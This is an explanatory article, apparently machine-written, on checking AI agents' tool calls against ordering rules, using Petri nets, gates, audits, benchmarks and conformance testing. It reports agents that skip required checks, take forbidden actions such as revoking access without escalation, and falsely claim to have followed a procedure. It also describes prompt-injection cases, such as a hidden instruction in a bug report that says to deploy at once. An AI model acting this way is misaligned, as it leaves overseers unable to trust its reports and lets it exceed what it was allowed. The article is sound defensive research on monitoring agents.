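# Checking that AI agent tool calls satisfy preconditions and causal dependencies

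## What are the preconditions and causal dependencies of a tool call?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. It does this by writing *tool calls*, which are requests for outside software to run a named function with given arguments, such as querying a database, paying an invoice, or releasing a new version of a program. Whether a tool call is correct often depends on information that isn't in the call. For example, the same call to pay an invoice is either correct or a serious error depending on whether a manager has approved the payment.

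A *precondition* is a condition that must hold at the moment a tool call runs. A *causal dependency* is a requirement that one event occur only after another has made it possible. The two concepts overlap but are not the same. For example, a payment has the precondition that the account holds enough money, whatever the agent did earlier, while an agent's edit to a file causally depends on someone having created the file. Checking either kind of requirement means comparing the agent's behaviour with a *specification*, a formal statement of which runs of the agent are acceptable.

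Most of the theory for this predates language models and comes from the study of concurrent systems, in which several things can happen at once. One standard model of these systems is the Petri net. Agents make the problem harder because their next action is difficult to predict. A conventional program calls functions in an order that a programmer wrote, whereas a language model selects the next call based on the text it has received, some of which an attacker may have written.

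### From request to result

A language model cannot execute a function itself, so it outputs a structured request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that either the developer's application or the provider's servers then run the operation and return the result to the conversation. Usually the application runs this process as a loop. It sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a machine-readable schema of the arguments it accepts. The model responds with one or more calls. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each call contains a unique identifier, a tool name and an object with the arguments, and the application returns a result with the same identifier. The application adds the results to the conversation and sends it back to the model, repeating the cycle until the model answers without calling a tool. OpenAI's *Function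 calling* describes the same cycle.

When a call fails, the application still returns a result, flagged as an error with an explanation, and the model can then try again. If parameters are missing, Anthropic expects the model to make two or three corrected attempts before apologising to the user. A program that refuses a call can also report the refusal as an error result.

A *trace* is the record of one run's messages, tool calls and tool results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs through a *monitor*, a program that reads a trace and reports whether a rule holds. The monitor had access only to the trace, not to the model's internal reasoning.

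The order of tool calls in a transcript may not match the order in which they ran. A model can output several calls in one response, and according to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the application decides whether to run them at once, one after another or in some mixture. All the results go back together in the next message. The order of execution matters when one call depends on another. The June 2026 text of *Parallel tool use* gives the example of a response in which one call creates a resource and another updates it. If the application runs both at the same time, the update may arrive first and fail. The application then returns the plain error message, and the model issues the update again.

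This recovery works because the file system enforces the dependency by refusing to update a file that does not exist. A deployment service, however, may well deploy a release that no human has approved. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) builds the same difference into a simulation of an agent that releases software. When the simulated agent calls its tools directly, ordinary calls made too early fail without effect, but an early deployment goes through. A rule that requires approval before deployment therefore needs a checker, because breaking it produces no error message.

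Some causal dependencies are visible in the data passed between calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard through which servers offer tools to models, dropped sessions in its July 28 revision, so a server can no longer use the connection to identify which earlier calls a new call belongs to. The protocol's draft text advises servers to return a handle instead, such as a shopping basket's identifier, which the model must pass as an argument in later calls. A call can't add an item to a basket until another call has created the basket and returned its identifier. The call may also depend on the time, since baskets in the draft's example expire after 24 hours of inactivity.

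### Four kinds of precondition

A tool call that pays an invoice might take an account number and an amount as arguments. It can be wrong in at least four ways, and a checker needs different information to detect each one.

Some preconditions concern the *arguments*. For example, a payment amount must be positive and below a fixed limit. These can be checked using only the call and the rule. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which a model's calls reliably follow the tool's schema, and advises developers to design schemas that don't allow senseless calls. For instance, a function with separate yes-or-no arguments for turning a light on and off allows a call that asks for both. Even a perfect schema can't show whether a payment is due.

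Other preconditions concern the present state. The account must hold enough money at the moment of payment. A balance checked five minutes ago may be out of date, since other people and programs also draw on the account. In Gu and Zhu's release system, an incident can freeze all releases while the agent is working. They suggest that the checker query the source of the freeze just before it allows a release.

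A precondition on *history* concerns what happened earlier in the run. For example, a manager must have approved the payment. You can't check this from the account balance or the call's arguments. Time limits can make such a rule stricter. Kekatos and colleagues give the examples of consent that is valid for only 24 hours and a limit on how many times an agent may operate a physical device within six hours.

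Finally, the account number must have come from the right place, such as the supplier's entry in the company's records and not the text of an incoming email. The record of where a value came from is its *provenance*. Provenance can be the only difference between a fraudulent call and a legitimate one, because a fraudulent account number can be well formed, the balance can cover the payment, and the manager may have approved the invoice in good faith.

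Kekatos and colleagues similarly divide policies by whether a monitor has to read only the current call, data from earlier in the trace, or the timing of earlier events. They put policies about the meaning of free text in a separate class, because rules over events and values cannot check them. For example, an email can go to a permitted recipient at a permitted time and still contain something harmful. Gu and Zhu acknowledge a similar limit. Their method covers a password leak that requires an action the workflow does not permit at that point, but not one where a permitted call carries the password in its arguments.

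Developers can also eliminate some preconditions by changing how tools are designed. OpenAI recommends that the application fill in an order number it already has, so there is no need to check where the model got it. It also recommends merging two functions that agents always call in sequence, so that agents can't call them in the wrong order. Merging isn't practical when a person has to look at an intermediate result or when other tasks need the steps separately, so those cases need an explicit rule about order.

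### Two runs that end in the same call

Kekatos and colleagues examine a recorded run from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that chain together calls that look harmless individually. In this run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a function that confirms a deletion, and then performs the deletion. The run satisfies the rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval. Removing only the confirmation leaves the same deletion with the same arguments, but the run then breaks the rule.

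A checker that reads only the pending call receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. It therefore either allows the deletion in the run without approval or blocks it in the run with approval. Adding conditions on the arguments does not help, because the arguments are the same.

The checker needs memory, though not necessarily much. To tell these two runs apart, it only has to store that an approval has occurred. It should also store what the approval was for. In the simplest version of their rule, Kekatos and colleagues discard the arguments and keep only the type of each action and the number of the run, so a confirmation for one entry would also cover the deletion of a different entry later in the same run. Their more specific rules, on the payee of a transfer and the recipient of a message, use the values in the calls.

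### The release example

How much a checker has to remember depends on how much freedom the rules leave. A small example shows this. It simplifies the case that Gu and Zhu study: a software agent writes a patch, has it tested and scanned for security problems, obtains a human approval and deploys, while an instruction hidden in the description of the bug may tell it to deploy at once. Five events remain:

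- *edit*: the agent writes the patch
- *test*: the tests run and pass
- *scan*: the security scan runs and finds nothing
- *approve*: a human approves the release
- *deploy*: the agent puts the release into production

The edit comes first, then the test and scan in either order, then the approval, then the deployment. The events *test* and *scan* each mean that the check has finished and passed. A model might request the test and then the deployment in a single response, in which case the test request would come first in the transcript even though the test had no result yet. The event *approve* is in the trace but is not a tool call, because a person performs it.

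Five events that each occur once have 5! = 120 possible orders. The rules fix the first event and the last two, so only the test and the scan can swap places, which leaves two correct orders.

Mathematically, such a rule is a *partial order*, which fixes the order of some pairs of events and leaves other pairs free. The notation a ≺ b means "a must come before b". No event may precede itself, and if a ≺ b and b ≺ c, then a ≺ c. The release example needs five direct requirements: edit ≺ test, edit ≺ scan, test ≺ approve, scan ≺ approve and approve ≺ deploy. Four more follow from these, such as edit ≺ deploy. Together they fix the order of nine of the ten possible pairs, leaving test and scan free to occur in either order. A checklist numbered from one to five would fix all ten, so if it listed test before scan, it would reject a correct run in which scan came first.

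The number of correct orderings grows quickly with the number of independent checks. With k checks instead of two, k! of the (k + 3)! orderings are correct, a share of 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)). Five checks give 120 correct orderings out of 40,320. If an agent varies the order of the checks, testing it against a single reference sequence will therefore reject most correct runs.

Test and scan are *concurrent*, meaning that neither depends on or excludes the other, so either may come first. Both parts of this definition are necessary. If the company has one test machine and both checks need it, either check may still go first, but they can no longer run at the same time. A list of permitted sequences does not distinguish this case from the original one, because the same two sequences are correct in both. A partial order over five fixed events also cannot represent a human rejecting the release,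 or a second release on the same day. To cover these cases, a model must represent what each event requires and what it leaves behind.

### The release example as a Petri net

A Petri net does this with *places*, which stand for conditions or resources, and *transitions*, which stand for actions. Places hold *marks*, and arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. Most of the literature calls marks "tokens", but Gu and Zhu avoid that word because it also refers to the units of text that language models process.

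The distribution of marks over the places is the *marking*, and it is the state of the net. Let M(p) be the number of marks in place p, let Pre(p, t) be the number that transition t takes from p, and let Post(p, t) be the number that t puts into p. The *firing rule* has two parts:

- t is *enabled*, meaning that it may occur, if M(p) ≥ Pre(p, t) for every place p.
- When t fires, the new marking is M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t) for every place p.

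The net for the release example has seven places and five transitions:

| Transition | Takes one mark from | Puts one mark into |
|---|---|---|
| edit | requested | untested, unscanned |
| test | untested | tested |
| scan | unscanned | scanned |
| approve | tested, scanned | approved |
| deploy | approved | live |

At the start, *requested* holds one mark and every other place is empty. Only *edit* has the mark it needs. Firing it removes that mark and puts one mark into *untested* and one into *unscanned*, so both *test* and *scan* are now enabled. If *test* fires, its mark moves from *untested* to *tested*, while the mark in *unscanned* stays where it is.

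Suppose the agent now follows the hidden instruction and proposes to deploy. The transition *deploy* requires a mark in *approved*, which is empty, so a gate that applies the firing rule blocks the call regardless of the instruction. Approval cannot occur yet either, because *scanned* is empty. Once *scan* fires, *tested* and *scanned* each hold one mark. The human's approval removes both and puts one mark in *approved*. Deployment moves that mark to *live*, after which no transition is enabled and the run is over.

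If the scan had come first, the run would have passed through a different intermediate marking and then reached the same one, with marks in *tested* and *scanned*. Neither that marking nor any later one records which check came first, and nothing later in the release depends on the order. The net has seven reachable markings: one before the edit, four for the combinations of finished and unfinished checks, one after the approval and one after the deployment. A gate for this process only has to store which of the seven applies. With k checks, there are 2^k combinations and so 2^k + 3 reachable markings.

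| Checks (k) | Places | Transitions | Reachable markings | Correct orderings | All orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 120 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 720 |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 35 | 120 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 1,027 | 3,628,800 | 6,227,020,800 |

Each additional check adds two places and one transition to the net that describes the process, while the number of markings roughly doubles and the number of correct orderings grows even faster. Listing every correct order soon becomes impractical. Listing markings stays practical for more checks, and some methods avoid both lists. One of these is unfolding, which expands the net into an acyclic net that shows every event with its causes.

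The net can also represent the single test machine by adding a place *machine* with one mark, which *test* and *scan* each take and put back. *Test* and *scan* can fire together at a marking M only if M(p) ≥ Pre(p, test) + Pre(p, scan) for every place p. The original net meets this condition after the edit, because the two checks take their marks from different places. The new net does not, because the checks together would need two marks in *machine*, which holds one. The University of Ottawa's *Introduction to Petri Nets* distinguishes an interleaving reading of a net from one with concurrency, in which a transition may take some time to execute. The two nets allow the same sequences if transitions fire one at a time and take no time, but if transitions can overlap, only the original net lets the test and the scan run together.

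Modelling a choice requires one more transition, *reject*, which takes the same two marks as *approve* and puts one into a new place, *stopped*. Whichever fires first leaves the other without marks, so only one can fire. The full model of Gu and Zhu, with 20 places and 18 transitions, includes such rejections as well as failed checks and release freezes. A modeller also decides whether an action uses up the condition it needs. Here *deploy* consumes the approval, and a standing permission would need an arrow that returns the mark.

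### Where a check can stand

A specification of this kind can be used to test an agent before deployment, check each call before it runs, and audit the records afterwards.

Before deploying the agent, developers can run it on prepared tasks with harmless tools and compare the traces with the specification. They can repeat a task many times and provoke rare orderings of events, for instance by delaying the result of the scan. These tests cover only the situations the developers thought of.

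A *gate* is a monitor between the agent and its tools that can refuse a call before it runs. It can prevent harm, but it has to decide using only past events. After a refusal, the agent receives an error and may propose something else. Gu and Zhu count each new proposal as overhead, since it takes another run of the model. A gate also works only if every relevant call passes through it. An agent that can reach the deployment service from a command line can bypass it. Anthropic notes that web search and other tools that run on the provider's servers have usually finished by the time the application receives the response. A gate inside the application is then too late to refuse the call.

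The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from changing their list of tools as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, so a server cannot replace the gate by hiding the deployment tool until the tests have run. The list may still depend on the caller's authorisation. The application has more freedom. OpenAI provides a setting that lets it restrict the model to a subset of the available tools.

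An audit comes too late to stop a call, but the auditor can read the whole run, including what followed the call. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that client software log tool usage for audits and that a human be able to deny a call. Working only from recorded runs, Kekatos and colleagues measured how often their rules raised an alarm. Such an alarm does not show that a gate would have prevented the attack, because a live agent might have tried another route after being refused. An audit is also limited by the quality of its log, and the traces they examined rarely recorded approvals.

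## How often do agents break the required order, and what reduces it?

Agents often complete a task while breaking the rules about how to do it, so a test that checks only the result misses many violations. Researchers usually measure agents with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and many benchmarks score only the outcome. In the release example, an agent that deployed a good patch without waiting for approval would get full marks on such a benchmark.

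### Correct results by forbidden routes

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents act as customer-service staff for an airline and an online shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy and tools that read or change a database. It passes a task if the final database matches the annotated goal. In 2024, even leading models such as GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the successor τ²-bench also checks natural-language assertions and has a telecom domain in which the agent depends on the customer to carry out some steps.

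The policies contain many preconditions that depend on earlier steps. For example, the agent must identify the customer, look up a booking before cancelling it, and get confirmation before making a change. *PolicyGuard* (2026) lists 43 separate requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy, of which 29 (67%) depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup, not just on the call's arguments.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations in runs that τ-bench counts as successes. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts against six conditions. One condition requires the agent's actions to follow the policy. Three require its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions to be true, and the other two concern the customer's wishes and questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes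 broke at least one condition. When only successes that met all six conditions were counted, GPT-5's score on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral's fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Mistral behind Kimi.

These figures overstate how often agents break ordering rules, because they also count false statements about refunds. In the airline domain, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of each model's errors. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts. Because they read only the marked cases, this check could find false alarms but not violations that the judge missed.

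*NOMOS* (2026) replays τ²-bench runs against rules compiled from the written policy. In airline runs that passed, its rule requiring prior confirmation would have blocked five of the six booking calls. Six calls are too few to estimate a rate, and the compiled rule may be stricter than the policy.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) classify violations by type. They placed a gate between τ²-bench's tools and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The gate stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 411 (24%) lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order, mostly because the agent had not yet identified the customer or read the record. However, 164 of the 411 broke only rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. The gate also stopped 338 calls that would have changed data without the customer's confirmation. Sankar and colleagues count these as authorisation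 failures, although confirmation is also an event that must come before the call.

Far fewer violations had any effect. When the same models ran without the gate, at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 conversations went through and changed data, according to a replay.

An agent's own account of a run is poor evidence that it followed the procedure. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow a handbook, describes failed runs in which the agent skipped a required verification and continued as if it had succeeded. In one task, the correct action was to hold a request and escalate it, but GPT-5.5 revoked an employee's access and completed the rest of the offboarding in every trial the researchers examined. It had already retrieved all the facts it needed to decide correctly. Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook.

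### Tests that check the route

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the procedure as well as the outcome. The first version of the benchmark, *AgentOrca*, has 663 tasks in five settings, including a bank and a vehicle licensing office. Each task asks for one main action, which has 2.65 constraints on average. The constraints can be joined by "and" or "or", or form a chain that the agent must verify in a fixed order. For example, before renewing vehicle insurance, the agent must verify first that the customer has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is currently insured. In some tasks a constraint fails and the agent should refuse.

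A program that encodes the constraints determines the correct outcome. An agent passes only if it violates no constraint, leaves the database in the same state as the program does, and makes every required verification call before the main action. The last condition catches agents that skip the checks but happen to act correctly. If an agent renews insurance without checking anything and the customer happens to qualify, the final database is the same as if the agent had checked.

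In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of these tasks and Llama 3.1 70B passed 31%. OpenAI's o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones Li and colleagues tested it on. All three models are now old. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used SOPBench with six models to study agents that follow procedures compiled into executable pseudo-code.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) focuses on preconditions on state. Some of its tools depend on a state that another tool controls, and the agent has to infer this dependency. The benchmark can check intermediate and final milestones for any sequence of calls. Tasks with state dependencies were difficult even for the strongest models of 2024.

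### Rules and scores in AgentLTL

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) break procedural errors down further by testing many small rules on each trace. They write the rules in a form of *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(search → F cite) means the agent must follow every search with a citation. G stands for "at every point from here on" and F for "now or at some later point". The first-order version of the logic adds variables for values in the trace, so one rule can require the agent to process every number a tool returned.

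The language also has ready-made conditions. Before(a, b) holds if the first call to a comes before the first call to b, and fails if either call is missing. Because it compares only first calls, Before(approve, deploy) would still hold if a second deployment ran without a second approval. The InstanceBefore condition compares particular occurrences and can cover that case.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

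C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose the agent in the release example requests approval through a tool, so the approval appears in the trace. With the weights from Elkoussy and Perez, the rule requiring the whole sequence *edit, test, scan, approve, deploy* has weight 4. The five rules for directly required pairs, such as approve ≺ deploy, have weight 3 each, as do the five rules requiring each call to occur exactly once. The total weight is 4 + 15 + 15 = 34.

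| Run | Broken rules | Weight lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit, test, scan, approve, deploy | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| edit, scan, test, approve, deploy | whole sequence | 4 | 0.88 |
| edit, test, scan, deploy, approve | whole sequence; approve ≺ deploy | 7 | 0.79 |
| edit, test, approve, deploy | whole sequence; edit ≺ scan; scan ≺ approve; exactly one scan | 13 | 0.62 |

The second run is also correct, but it loses points because the sequence rule accepts only one order of the test and the scan. The third run deploys without approval and still scores 0.79. The score is a weighted average, so it doesn't show whether a run was acceptable. Judging that requires the results for individual rules, which AgentLTL also reports.

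### Order is the weakest layer

The AgentLTL benchmark has twelve workflow templates, including loops, branches and procedures that process every item in a list. The prompt spells out the procedure. In one template, the agent calls a tool with 1, then 2, and so on, adding even results once and odd results twice until the total reaches a target. If the target is 10 and the tool returns 2 and then 5, the agent should stop after the second call, with a total of 2 + 5 + 5 = 12. A program generates each task along with a reference run, the expected answer and the rules. The reference runs contain between 2 and 50 calls.

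Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models. They ran each template six times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 360 runs per model and setting. They group the rules into six layers. The last column of the table below shows the share of rules that the worst and best models satisfied without a gate.

| Layer | What a rule requires | Weight | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The right branch, and no call from the forbidden one | 2 | 65–100% |
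| L2 | Arguments that follow from the prompt | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| L3 | The whole sequence of calls in order | 4 | 11–69% |
| L4 | The right order within pairs of calls | 3 | 14–81% |
| L5 | The right number of calls to each tool | 3 | 86–98% |
| L6 | Exact arguments, including computed values | 1 | 68–100% |

All seven models did worst on the whole sequence, partly because a single missing or misplaced call breaks the sequence rule. The rules on pairs are less strict, but most models did poorly on those too.

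Some of the measured misordering was probably harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the whole sequence in only 15% of cases, yet it gave the correct final answer in 94% of its runs and satisfied 96% of the rules on exact arguments. Many of those arguments are results of earlier calls, so the model must usually have made calls in an order that supplied the data it needed. It could still break the sequence rule by processing the even numbers in a list before the odd ones. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts, such as batching calls into one parallel step, when following the procedure takes too much work. A specification based on a partial order could separate harmless reordering from broken dependencies.

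Following the rules doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance, 87%, but answered only 43% of the tasks correctly.

The tools in this benchmark perform fixed arithmetic on integers and have no side effects, so the expected answer is certain. Their generic names give the models no hints about the procedure. But the benchmark doesn't test preconditions on a changing state, because no call can spend money, lock a record or make another call impossible. The tools also never return noisy results or fail halfway, and no human has to approve anything. The error rates may therefore be quite different for agents that use real business software.

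Elkoussy and Perez also checked whether tool results supported agents' answers. They asked three models where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 open-source Python projects. By their strict standard, an answer counted as supported only if every file and name in it had appeared in a file that the agent opened. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs, but none of those answers was supported. Gemma-4-31B's results were almost the same. Across the models, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular projects to 24% for the least popular. This suggests that the models often relied on memory, although the projects also differ in size and complexity. A prompt that demanded evidence mostly led the two larger models to refuse more often.

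### Blocking calls and terminating runs

A gate can apply the same rules while the agent is working, as long as it enforces only those whose violations later calls can't fix. Elkoussy and Perez tested two versions. The first blocks a violating call and returns a warning, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. The second has no such override and terminates the run after three violations of the same rule. The table shows average compliance and the share of correct answers, both in percent.

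| Model | Compliance: no gate | Warning | Termination | Correct answers: no gate | Warning | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 96.1 | 87.7 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.3 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
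| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 86.7 | 53.0 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance in five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the whole sequence in 76% of cases, up from 12%. The models seldom overrode a warning by repeating the blocked call. They did so after about 1% of sequence warnings and 4% of argument warnings.

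The average share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points with a gate, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than without one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance rose by 9 points, while its share of correct answers fell by 23. A gate that enforces a single reference order can interrupt a run that would have reached the right answer.

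Elkoussy and Perez write that termination was the worst setting for four of the seven models. In their detailed results, termination gave three models their lowest compliance and five their lowest share of correct answers. Termination hurts because a model that has made a mistake can't correct it or make its remaining calls, so the run also breaks the rules about those calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash satisfied 65% of the branching rules without a gate and 21% with termination. Qwen3.5-397B, which made few mistakes to begin with, reached its highest compliance with termination.

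Outside a benchmark, stopping a run can itself cause damage. If the gate ends the run after the agent has charged a customer but before it has recorded the order, the customer has paid for an order that doesn't exist. Elkoussy and Perez note that the right response may be to undo earlier steps or call a human, depending on the task.

What a refusal says can also affect the result. In the τ²-bench experiments of Sankar and colleagues, the Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate and 68.9% with a gate whose refusals stated only that the call had not run. When the refusals also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, the models completed 70.9%. The number of recovered actions rose from 34 to 48 with the hints. Four of the five models completed more tasks with hints than with bare refusals, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9%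 to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so chance may explain some of these differences.

### Training on the compliance score

Training can reduce violations before a gate has to block them. Elkoussy and Perez used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours the attempts with the highest reward. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the correct answer and a quarter for similarity to the reference run. Partial compliance earned partial reward, so the model could still learn from the correct steps in an attempt with a wrong answer.

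They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 tasks from 15 simplified templates, most of them with three to seven calls. On 39 test tasks from two templates left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% (from 3 tasks to 18), and compliance rose from 62.8% to 80.3%. Correct answers rose by the same 38.5 points on 39 tasks that used familiar templates with new tool names, so the model hadn't just memorised the names. The reward had three parts, so the gains can't be attributed to the compliance score alone.

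On the full benchmark, training raised correct answers from 13% to 57% and compliance from 56% to 78%. The average number of calls per run fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model had often cycled through the tools without making progress. The trained model still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branches. On a simplified nested-loop template from the training set, correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez found that the untrained model had passed those tasks with very short runs that never executed the nested loop. The trained model attempted the loop but failed to stop it correctly.

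## How is a system tested against a specification with concurrency?

A test that expects a single reference sequence rejects correct runs that take another order, as Elkoussy and Perez's strictest rule did. *Conformance testing* avoids this by deriving the tests from a model of all permitted behaviour. The tester stands in for the system's environment, sending inputs and comparing the outputs with what the model allows. It doesn't need access to the system's internals, which helps with language models because nobody can tell from a language model's weights which tool it will call next.

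### Input-output conformance

The standard definition of agreement in this field is *input-output conformance*, or *ioco*, which Jan Tretmans developed in the 1990s. After every trace of the specification, the system may produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Ponce de León (2013), who works on the testing of concurrent systems, gives the formula as

i ioco s ⇔ ∀σ ∈ traces(s): out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

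Here i is the implementation (the system under test) and s is the specification. The condition must hold for every trace σ of s. The set out(i after σ) contains everything the implementation can do next once σ has happened.

This set can also include silence, written δ. A system is silent, or *quiescent*, if it will produce nothing more until it receives another input. Testers usually detect silence with a timer, but with an agent they can see it directly, because a model that has finished its response produces nothing until the application sends it new text.

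In the release example, the agent is the system under test. Its tool calls are outputs, marked "!", and the tool results and the human's decision are inputs, marked "?". Each check is now two events, a call and a result. The table compares two agents after the edit is finished. Agent A follows the procedure, and agent B deploys without the scan.

| Events since the edit | Specification allows | Agent A | Agent B |
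|---|---|---|---|
| none | !test or !scan | !test | !test |
| !test | !scan | !scan | silence |
| !test, ?passed | !scan | not reached | !deploy |
| !test, !scan, ?passed, ?clean | silence | silence | not reached |
| !test, !scan, ?passed, ?clean, ?approved | !deploy | !deploy | not reached |

Agent A conforms. It always requests the test first, and the specification allows either order, so {!test} is a subset of {!test, !scan}. Agent B first fails by waiting for the test result when it should have requested the scan. It fails again one step later when it deploys, because {!deploy} is not a subset of {!scan}.

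A harmless agent that requests the test, waits for the result and then requests the scan would fail in the same way. A tester who wants to accept this agent can treat the agent and its tools as a single system. The outputs are then finished checks, as in the Petri net for the release, and the only inputs are the human's decisions. This combined system conforms because it runs the test and then the scan without falling silent in between.

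The formula only covers traces of the specification. If a human approves the release before the scan has finished, the trace is not in the specification, so ioco accepts anything the agent does next, including an immediate deployment. ioco also accepts any response to a bug description that contains a hidden instruction, unless the specification includes such descriptions among its inputs. A specification meant for testing therefore has to include mistaken and hostile inputs, along with the expected response to each.

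### What sequential tests miss

Traces in ioco are sequences, so a specification can express that two events are concurrent only by allowing both orders. This is too weak if the events must be independent. Suppose two reviewers must judge a patch without influencing each other. If the second reviewer always reads the first one's verdict before giving their own, the verdicts still arrive in a permitted order, so ioco accepts the system.

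Ponce de León, Haar and Longuet (2014), in *Model Based Testing for Concurrent Systems with Labeled Event Structures*, describe a real security case. Researchers had shown that messages from a French electronic passport could be linked to each other, so an attacker could trace the person carrying it. The missing property was causal independence between the messages. A list of permitted sequences can't express this independence, because every sequence puts the messages in some order, as it would if one had caused the other.

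Sequential testing also needs many tests. Suppose a system responds to input i₁ with output o₁ and, independently, to input i₂ with output o₂. Ponce de León lists four sequential test cases for it, because the tester can start with either input and can send the second input before or after the first output. A single partially ordered test covers the same behaviour by making each output depend on its own input and leaving everything else unordered.

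Five independent checks can occur in 120 different orders. If the human rejects the patch and the checks run again, there are 120² = 14,400 possible orders across the two rounds. A partially ordered test contains five unordered events for the first round and five for the second.

### Event structures

Writing such tests requires a model with explicit causes. An *event structure* is a set of events with two relations. *Causality*, written e ≤ e′, means e must have happened for e′ to happen. *Conflict*, written e # e′, means the two events can't both happen in the same run. Each event has a label, such as "test", and only finitely many causes. Conflict is inherited, so if e # e′ and e′ ≤ e″, then e # e″. Two events are *concurrent* if they are related by neither causality nor conflict.

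In the release example, *approve* and *reject* are in conflict. Because *approve* is a cause of *deploy*, *reject* also conflicts with *deploy*.

A *configuration* is a set of events that can have happened so far. It must contain the causes of each of its events and no two events in conflict. For example, {edit, scan} is a configuration, but {edit, approve} isn't, because approval requires the test and the scan. The configuration {edit, test, scan} is the same whether the test or the scan happened first.

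### Unfoldings and finite prefixes

Specifications are rarely written as event structures, but *unfolding* converts a Petri net into one. Unfolding starts with an artificial first event that supplies the initial marks. It then finds a transition for which all the marks it needs could be present at the same time, and adds an event for that firing and new copies of the places that receive its marks. It repeats this step as long as it can. Exactly one event fills each copy of a place, so the causes of every later event are unambiguous. Two events that need the mark from the same copy are in conflict.

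Concurrency does not enlarge the unfolding. The release net with ten checks has 1,027 reachable markings, but its unfolding has 13 events, one for each transition. According to Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *On-the-fly Unfolding with Optimal Exploration for Linear Temporal Logic Model Checking*, unfoldings are often exponentially smaller than the graph of reachable markings. Building them can still take a lot of computation. Rodríguez, Sousa and colleagues (2015), in *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction*, note that current algorithms slow down as the unfolding grows, and that adding events requires them to solve an NP-complete problem, for which no fast general method is known.

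A net with a loop has an infinite unfolding. Suppose a rejection sends the agent back to work instead of ending the release, so *reject* now puts its mark into *requested*. The unfolding then contains a first edit, a second edit after the first rejection, a third after the second, and so on. The tester gets a *finite prefix* of the unfolding by stopping at *cut-off events*. In the simplest version, an event is a cut-off if it leads to the same marking as one of its own causes. The first rejection is a cut-off because it restores the initial marking.

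### Deriving tests from the release net

*Model-based Testing for Concurrent Systems* (Ponce de León, Haar and Longuet, 2016) shows how to turn such a prefix into tests. The example below applies the method to the release net with the loop and treats the agent and its tools as one system.

1. *Label the transitions.* The human's decisions, *approve* and *reject*, are inputs. The outputs are *edit*, *test*, *scan* and *deploy*.
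2. *Unfold the net up to the cut-offs.* This gives six events: *edit*, *test*, *scan*, *approve*, *deploy* and *reject*.
3. *Add the outputs that can still follow.* After the rejection, the system can edit, test and scan again before it needs another decision. These three events bring the total to nine.
4. *Separate conflicting inputs.* A tester can't both approve and reject the same patch, so each test contains only one of the two decisions.
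5. *Run each test.* The tester sends the inputs in the test and compares the outputs.

The third step prevents false alarms. Without it, the test would end at the rejection and allow no further action from the agent, so a correct agent that started to repair its patch would fail.

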